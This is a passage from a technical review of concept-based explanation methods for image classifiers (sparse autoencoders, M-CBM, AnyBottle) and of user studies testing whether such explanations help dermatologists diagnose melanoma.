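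HU-MCD then groups the pieces and represents each concept by several directions instead of one. It splits an image's activation vector φ into a part for each concept and a remainder, φ = φ₁ + … + φₖ + φᵣ. If only a weighted sum with weights *w* separates this layer from the class score, the score splits in the same way:

*w* · φ = *w* · φ₁ + … + *w* · φₖ + *w* · φᵣ

If a score of 2.0 consists of 0.9 from one concept, 0.6 from another and 0.5 from the remainder, the analyst knows that a quarter of the score is unexplained, a figure that ACE and CRAFT don't provide.

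Grobrügge and colleagues had 41 online participants match a highlighted region in a photograph to one of five groups of examples from the same class. Participants were right 70 percent of the time with HU-MCD, 43 percent with ACE and 31 percent with MCD, which HU-MCD builds on. They found 67 percent of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46 percent for ACE and 50 percent for MCD. So even for familiar subjects such as zebras and police vans, they could not recognise a third of the best method's concepts. HU-MCD's better outlines also depend indirectly on human annotation, because its segmentation model learned from masks that people had annotated.

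### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder converts the activations *a* into a list of weights *h*, one per dictionary entry, and the decoder uses these to reconstruct the activations:

*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*a* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*_d *h* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

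‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σⱼ *h*ⱼ

averaged over the images. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large weights, so most weights end up at zero. Each dictionary entry, or feature, is a direction in the activation space, like a concept activation vector without any labelled examples to say what it represents. The dictionary can have more entries than the layer has units, which matters because many researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have units.

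De Santis used a dictionary of 512 features to represent a layer of 2,048 activations in a network that sorts skin lesions into seven classes. Each image activated about 17 features on average. The network kept about 97 percent of its balanced accuracy when activations reconstructed from these features replaced the originals, so the features captured most of the information used for classification. No single configuration worked for every dataset, and someone had to inspect the features to judge whether they made sense.

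### A bottleneck model built from features

De Santis turns the features into a concept bottleneck model called M-CBM. The method first removes rarely active features. For each remaining feature, it gives the multimodal model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. GPT-4.1 proposes a name, which must not be a class name. Software merges features whose names mean nearly the same thing.

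The name is only a hypothesis about the feature, so GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as "present" or "absent". Half of these images activate the feature. The bottleneck model learns from these labels, ignoring missing entries, instead of using the feature itself as the concept score.

The table gives accuracy in percent when an average of about five concepts account for 95 percent of the contributions to a class score. The ordinary networks have no such limit. The table uses a version of VLG-CBM that checks every concept on every image, because the original checks for a concept only in images of the classes it is supposed to belong to, which leaks the class.

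| Model | Birds | Skin lesions (balanced) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| M-CBM | 73.7 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| VLG-CBM | 69.1 | 64.6 | Too costly to run |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1 | 64.3 | 62.2 |

M-CBM scores 3 to 5 points below the ordinary network, a smaller loss than its competitors have. De Santis also replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label the bird images for those phrases. The real names gave better accuracy when decisions used three to five concepts, but with ten or more, the random phrases did about as well. With that many concepts, accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything.

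The concept predictions had a mean AUC of 0.90 for birds and 0.81 for skin lesions, but the labels used for testing also came from GPT-4.1. On the bird data, GPT-4.1 agreed with only 69 percent of the human labels, although the human labels are themselves unreliable.

The vocabulary also depends on which model generates the names. When De Santis used an open model instead of GPT-4.1, the names were more generic and more of them were merged, leaving 38 skin concepts instead of 73. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 69.3 percent. Two dermatologists, each using one of these models, would get similar diagnoses but choose from very different lists of reasons.

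### Keeping only the useful concepts

A dictionary can contain thousands of features, too many for anyone to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, select a small set using a "teacher", an ordinary classifier that receives the same image representation. The bottleneck model starts with one concept and gains another in each round:

1. Software calculates the residual *R*, the part of the teacher's outputs that the current concepts can't reproduce.
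2. It takes the images with the largest residuals and looks for regions that matter to the teacher but not to the bottleneck model.
3. Among the features active in those regions, it adds the one with the highest score, ‖*c*ⱼᵀ*R*‖ / ‖*c*ⱼ‖, where *c*ⱼ lists feature *j*'s activations across all images.

Suppose there is one output and the residuals for three images are 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2. A feature active only in the first image, with activations (1, 0, 0), scores 0.9. A feature equally active in all three images scores 0.8 / √3 = 0.46, so the method adds the first feature. The rounds stop when the model is about as accurate as the teacher or no longer improves.

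In the final stage of training, the model receives only the first few concepts on its list, and the number varies at random. It can therefore predict from any number of concepts and stop once its confidence is high enough. In one example, two concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with over 90 percent confidence, while a difficult picture of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95 percent.

The table shows the results on six image datasets. The accuracy gap is the model's balanced accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points. The consistency score is higher when the images that most activate a concept have similar content.

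| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten everyday classes | 34 | +0.3 | 0.32 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 0.11 |
| Twenty animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 0.33 |
| Fifteen machines | 110 | +0.3 | 0.23 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 0.16 |
| Seven types of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 | 0.09 |

The concepts were more consistent than those of four competing methods in 22 of 24 comparisons. Skin lesions were the hardest case, with the most concepts, the least consistent concepts and the largest loss of accuracy. Reaching even 90 percent of the model's own accuracy required 135 concepts. The original dictionary came from general web images, and without further training on skin lesions the accuracy gap was 12.4 points. The method may therefore help a hospital least where its images are most specialised.

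### Where people are still needed

These methods all find patterns without a labelled vocabulary. But a dermatologist can't use "feature 212" as a reason, and turning a pattern into a usable concept takes judgement at every step.

The first is naming. An automated agent named one of AnyBottle's concepts "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. Stammer and colleagues noticed the error by looking at the images. AnyBottle uses the feature's activation directly and adds the name only at the end, so a wrong name doesn't affect accuracy. Stammer and colleagues did not require people to check the names in their experiments, but they recommend human review before anyone relies on such a model for important decisions.

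Once a feature has been named, the name also has to fit new images. The images that activate a feature most strongly are the most likely to fit its name, so a check should include weaker activations too. It should also include images that don't activate the feature. If a feature called "streaks" responds only to streaks in dark lesions, every image that activates it could show streaks, but the explanation would still miss streaks in pale lesions.

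Names also have to match the terms clinicians use. In one melanoma explanation from M-CBM, "blue-white veil" corresponded to a standard sign, but the concept with the largest contribution was "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". A dermatologist who agreed about the colour but not the borders could not answer yes or no when asked whether the concept was present. Some concepts have no clinical equivalent, such as AnyBottle's skin concept "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which is not a sign of disease. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether such a concept is harmless or a reason to distrust the network.

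Stammer and colleagues reply that people can check a few dozen names but not thousands. Checking concepts takes less time than labelling a whole dataset. At 50 images per concept and 3 seconds per answer, checking 34 concepts takes about 1.4 hours. The 73 skin concepts in M-CBM would take 3 hours, and AnyBottle's 447 would take nearly 19. At the same speed, one annotator would need 167 hours to label 10,000 images for 20 concepts.

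The saving disappears if the alternative is a small labelled set. Labelling 340 lesions for 18 established signs takes about 5 hours, and the resulting concepts already have names that dermatologists know. If the name given to a discovered concept fails its check, someone also has to find and test a better one, or drop the concept and accept any loss of accuracy.

Discovery is therefore more convincing for auditing a network than for explaining its output in a consultation. It can also add to an expert's list of concepts. An auditor who finds a group of rulers can add "ruler" to the list and label a few dozen examples to test whether the melanoma score depends on it.

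## Whether concept explanations help the people who decide

A model can name the right signs without improving diagnosis. Only studies with people can show whether a dermatologist decides better when she reads "grey patterns" beside the recommendation, and such studies are uncommon. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20 percent of evaluations of explainable AI involve users, and only about 5 percent have real users do their real work. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 274 healthcare papers in full and excluded 84 because nobody had tested the system on users, and another 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge.

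### Four outcomes

An explanation can affect the accuracy of users' decisions, their confidence in their own decisions, their trust in the system's decisions and their reliance on its wrong advice. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, which for melanoma means that they match the biopsy result. Studies usually measure confidence and trust by asking users to rate them.

Reliance on wrong advice is a behaviour, which researchers can measure as the share of the system's mistakes that the user accepts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which did not study concepts, notes that such reliance can result from excessive trust, but also from the user's own error or a wish to avoid responsibility. Ratings are a poor substitute for this measure. Kraft and colleagues cite 2021 work showing that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice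 and still rely on it.

With two possible diagnoses, accuracy depends on agreement with the system as follows:

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the share of cases in which the system is right, *a* is how often the user agrees with it when it is right, and *b* is how often the user agrees when it is wrong. Suppose the system is right in 80 percent of cases, and an explanation makes users 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong. The users' accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, although they are no better at spotting mistakes. If the system were right half the time, the same explanation would not change their accuracy.

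### Three rounds with 116 clinicians

Chanda and colleagues tested their melanoma system with 116 clinicians, including 82 board-certified dermatologists and 33 residents. In the first phase, the clinicians diagnosed 15 dermoscopic images without help. In the second, they saw the same images with the system's diagnosis, and in the third, they also saw its explanation. At least two weeks passed between phases, and nobody told them the images were the same.

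The explanation named the detected criteria, outlined where each one was and showed whether the evidence was strong or weak. The outlines replaced coloured heat maps because the two dermatologists who advised on the design found that the colours hid the lesion.

The clinicians had a balanced accuracy of 66.2 percent on their own and 72.3 percent with the system's diagnosis. The table shows what changed when they also received explanations. The averages for confidence and trust combine figures that the paper gives separately for certain and uncertain predictions.

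| Outcome | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.34 |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% | 0.009 |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | 0.126 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.5 | 7.8 | < 0.0001 |
| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.0 | < 0.0001 |

The extra 0.9 points of accuracy could easily be due to chance. With explanations, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 stayed the same. The system's balanced accuracy was 81 percent, so a clinician who copied every recommendation would have done better than the average participant in any phase.

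#### Confidence and trust

Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12 percent and trust by 18 percent. Both increases are statistically clear, but each was less than 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, or about 3.5 percent of the starting value. The reported percentages are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, which gives more weight to increases. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the changes are +100 and −50 percent, which average to +25 percent even though the average rating is still 3.

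Trust depended mostly on whether the clinician agreed with the system's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher the more the system's criteria overlapped with those the clinician had chosen in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because the system often gave the unhelpful explanation "melanoma simulator".

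Clinicians should trust a recommendation less when the system is uncertain about it. The explanations raised trust, but users trusted uncertain predictions about as much as certain ones. In the third phase, when the system displayed its uncertainty, average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Users may have overlooked the uncertainty wording or not known how to use it.

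#### Wrong advice

Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.8 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the explanations may have done no harm here, or may have made clinicians considerably more likely to accept it.

If the system was right in 81 percent of cases, the agreement figures imply that agreement with correct advice rose from about 80 to 82 percent. In the formula for accuracy, that rise adds about 1.5 points, and the extra agreement with wrong advice subtracts about 0.9. The net gain is roughly half a point, close to the small gain the study measured. On these estimates, the explanations made clinicians agree more often but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

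Agreement with wrong advice also doesn't always show reliance on it, because a clinician may make the same mistake without help. A better measure of reliance would count the lesions that she diagnosed correctly in the first phase but got wrong after seeing the system's advice.

#### Who gained

Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who regularly took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained more from explanations than from the diagnosis alone. Those who rarely used a dermatoscope had the highest accuracy of any group with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added.

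One plausible reason for the decline is that the term "polymorphous vessels" helps only clinicians who can recognise them. A clinician who can't may do best by accepting the diagnosis, and an explanation gives her more opportunities to reject it. But some of the decline could be chance, because a group that scores unusually well in one phase will tend to score lower in the next, regardless of what it is shown.

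### The eye-tracking study

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 76 dermatologists while recording their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with the system's diagnosis alone and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation. Most took part online using their own webcams, and 25 wore an eye-tracking device on site.

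| Group | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 dermatologists | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| Webcam, 51 dermatologists | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Device, 25 dermatologists | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

This time, the average gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant. One image is worth 6.25 points, so the gain amounts to about one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, declined for 20 and stayed the same for 22. If explanations had no effect, a split between improvements and declines at least this uneven would occur about 8 percent of the time, so the evidence for a benefit is moderate.

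Participants gave only a diagnosis, so the study has no ratings of confidence or trust. For wrong predictions, it compared eye movements and found no significant difference between the phases. Reliance can be roughly estimated from how often dermatologists agreed with the system. In the 753 cases with usable eye-tracking data, they agreed 85.5 percent of the time without explanations and 87.4 percent with them. Accuracy rose by more than agreement did. If both figures covered the same cases, agreement with wrong advice would have to have fallen slightly. But the accuracy figures cover all 1,216 diagnoses, so the gap may only reflect the different sets of cases.

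The dermatologists made more eye fixations, moments when the eye rests on one point, when they disagreed with the system. With the diagnosis alone, they averaged 14.2 fixations when they agreed and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues interpret the higher counts during disagreement as greater mental effort. The increase with explanations is harder to interpret, since an explanation also adds more to look at on the screen.

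#### A change in the system

The earlier system computed its diagnosis from the criteria it had detected. To improve accuracy, Chanda and colleagues gave the version used in the eye-tracking study a separate output for the diagnosis, which could also learn from images without concept labels. The network still predicted the criteria, but they no longer determined the diagnosis, and this affects what its explanations mean.

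An explanation from the new system could therefore name a sign that was present but had little to do with the recommendation. The measured gain in accuracy is still valid, because a dermatologist can benefit from having a sign pointed out whether or not the system used it. But the gain is evidence that concepts help as a second reading of the lesion, not that it helps to know how the network reached its answer.

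### The order of the phases

In both studies, the phase with explanations came last and used the same images in the same order as before. Any improvement from seeing the images again, getting used to the task or taking more care would therefore look like an effect of the explanations.

If explanations raise accuracy by *e* points and a second reading raises it by *r* points, both studies measured *e* + *r*. A crossover design can separate the two effects by having half the participants start with explanations and half start without. Accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them is then *e* − *r* for the first group and *e* + *r* for the second, so the average over both groups is *e*. This assumes that explanations seen in the first reading do not affect accuracy in the second.

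*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, finds that comparisons of clinicians with and without AI typically randomise the order of cases or use a crossover design with a break between readings. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Cerebral Aneurysms Using the HeadXNet Model*, for example, eight clinicians read 115 scans twice. Half the clinicians began with the AI's markings and half without, and they switched after 14 days. The markings outlined suspected aneurysms and were not concept explanations.

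Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first reading may have influenced the second, but point to research showing that physicians rarely recognise medical images they have seen before. That research concerns memory for particular X-rays and other scans, so it does not rule out an effect of practice with the task or the system. The 2022 ratings have the same problem, since clinicians may trust a system more simply because they have used it before.

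### Why the two results differ

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why explanations significantly raised participants' accuracy in the second study but not in the first. Participants had fewer tasks because they no longer rated their confidence and trust. The system was more accurate, at 86.5 percent compared with 81 percent. It also showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the first study, by their account, showed every predicted explanation, including doubtful ones.

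The third reason doesn't quite match the earlier paper, in which Chanda and colleagues describe showing every criterion the system detected with a confidence above 0.7, or only the highest-confidence criterion if none passed that threshold. Participants in the first study may still have seen more criteria per lesion, but they should have seen a low-confidence criterion only when no other criterion passed.

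Chance alone could account for the difference between the two results. The gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points, and the published P-values imply a standard error of roughly 1.4 points for the 1.9-point difference. A true gain of 1 to 2 points would be compatible with both studies.

The studies also differ on who benefits. The eye-tracking study found no correlation between experience and the gain from explanations (−0.08). It measured experience in years of practice, whereas the earlier study measured it by how often clinicians used a dermatoscope and whether they were involved in research on it. A dermatologist can practise for 20 years and rarely use a dermatoscope. Elsewhere in medicine, the pattern can be reversed. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly.

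### How many concepts people can use

Explanations in the dermatology studies listed only a few signs at a time, but many methods produce much longer ones. To test how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues studied 125 online workers who had little knowledge of machine learning. Each worker saw ten photographs of scenes. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group instead saw ten example images for each of four scene types, a form of explanation that people preferred to heat maps in an earlier study.

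The workers who were given concepts had to mark which ones were present in the photograph. The software added up the weights of the marked concepts and displayed a score for each of the four scenes. The workers used these scores to guess which scene the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
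| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people spent longer on each image but less time on each concept (about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, versus 2.2 with 8), and they missed more of the concepts present. The recognition figures don't count concepts that workers marked by mistake, so they may overstate the accuracy of those who marked many concepts.

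The last column gives the scene that scored highest on the concepts each worker marked. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose only photographs for which the correct concept labels led to the model's actual output. A worker who marked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 percent, so the missing 35 points are entirely due to mistakes in recognising concepts. Accurate concept labels in the dataset are not enough if users can't recognise the concepts themselves.

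Concepts had an advantage of only 4.8 points over example images. With about 31 people per group and widely varying individual results, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The example images also took less time.

When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82 percent of the workers preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. Their results suggest a lower limit, since recognition had already dropped by more than 10 points at 16 concepts and predictions of the model's output never improved. Dermatologists might manage more concepts, because they know their vocabulary better than online workers know a list of 32 household objects, but the 18 criteria in the melanoma vocabulary would still be a lot to check for every lesion.

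This experiment measured whether people understood the model, not whether they made better decisions. Someone who can predict that a model will call a lesion melanoma may not know whether the lesion is melanoma.

### When people correct the concepts

Researchers often call their tests of corrections to concept bottleneck models "human intervention" even when no people take part. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) states that its corrections are simulated. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where a text description of the image serves as the bottleneck, the software adds the top-ranked concept of the correct class to the description. This raises accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, but choosing that concept requires knowing the correct class, which a doctor using the model to make a diagnosis would not yet know.

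*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses stored concept labels for each image instead. On the bird photographs of CUB, raising the scores of the concepts recorded as present increased accuracy from 76.5 to 83.2 percent. This corrected 60.7 percent of the errors (about 830) but made 9.9 percent of the correct predictions wrong (about 440). Corrections can therefore do harm even when they match the dataset's labels, and people will also make mistakes. The workers in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues missed more than a quarter of the concepts present, even with a list of eight.

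*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied how real people intervene, in one study with experts and another with lay participants. The experts' interventions were split almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting features. Lay participants with accurate models mostly made adjustments, and nearly 75 percent of their interventions changed whether a concept was present. Accurate models have few errors to correct, so these participants were probably testing how changes affected the output.

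Participants in both studies intervened less over time. The paper argues that they needed fewer interventions as they came to understand the model. It concedes that the novelty may have worn off, but notes that lay participants continued to intervene more when the concepts were wrong. Their recall of concepts also eventually improved. These findings suggest that correcting concepts can teach people how a model behaves. However, the decline in interventions doesn't show that decisions became more accurate, and it could also occur if users stopped checking.

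People can also make a model worse, as the online workers did when they chose bird concepts for Barker and colleagues. Neither result shows how well dermatologists would do with a vocabulary they know. A suitable test would give dermatologists a model with some wrong concepts and compare their diagnoses when they can correct the model and when they can't.

### Recent trials without concepts

Several recent trials have tested other kinds of explanation. None used concepts that a network predicted, so they are only indirect evidence.

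*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare charts a patient's risk over time, lists the measurements that contributed most and summarises them in text. The study balanced the order of conditions across participants, which avoids the main weakness of the dermatology studies. Confidence rose and perceived workload fell, but diagnostic accuracy stayed about the same, though a trial this small could have missed a modest change. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively to challenge the system, while junior clinicians used the system to structure their own analysis.

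Kraft and colleagues had eight professionals mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. Their transparent version of the AI showed its confidence and which signals had influenced each detection, much as a heat map does for pixels. When the professionals used it to review marks they had already made, their performance on individual events was about 30 percent better (at the median) than with the AI's output alone. Performance was measured as agreement with the clinical standard the AI had learned from, so part of the gain may reflect people adopting the AI's conventions. The review took more time, and most participants preferred to have assistance from the start.

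Timing may matter for concept explanations too. A dermatologist who records her own diagnosis before seeing the advice "melanoma, because of streaks" can compare the two. Both dermatology studies showed the advice together with the image, so neither tested this.

Written explanations can also be too persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without checking them closely, and proposes showing supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that neither text nor visual explanations significantly changed how often people followed correct or incorrect suggestions, but that showing the AI's confidence helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. In the melanoma study, by contrast, trust did not vary with the system's stated certainty, possibly because a phrase such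 as "some evidence" is easier to overlook than a number.

### The missing comparison with heat maps

Neither dermatology study included a group that saw only heat maps. Both showed the names of the signs and outlined their locations, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can attribute the effect only to the combination. The outlines came from Grad-CAM, so the extra accuracy in the eye-tracking study could be due to the names, the outlines or both.

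Other evidence can't fill this gap. In the trial with 457 clinicians, heat maps added 1.5 points of accuracy when the advice was sound, between the 0.9 and 2.8 points for concepts. But the diseases, the participants and the quality of the advice all differed. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred concepts to heat maps because concepts resembled human reasoning. Preferences affect whether people use a system, but they don't show which explanation leads to better decisions.

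A trial comparing the explanations directly would show every reader the same recommendations in four forms: the diagnosis alone, with a heat map, with named concepts, and with both. The order would vary between readers. The trial would also need enough wrong recommendations to measure how much readers rely on them, including some caused by a ruler in the image or another feature outside the concept vocabulary.

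A trial comparing concepts with heat maps would have to be large. In the eye-tracking study, the change in accuracy varied between dermatologists with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the variation were similar and concepts were 1 point better than heat maps, a trial would need about 740 dermatologists, each reading 16 images with each type of explanation, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With three times as many images per reader, about 250 dermatologists might be enough. They would need several sittings, because readers in the eye-tracking study's pilot tired after about 20 images.
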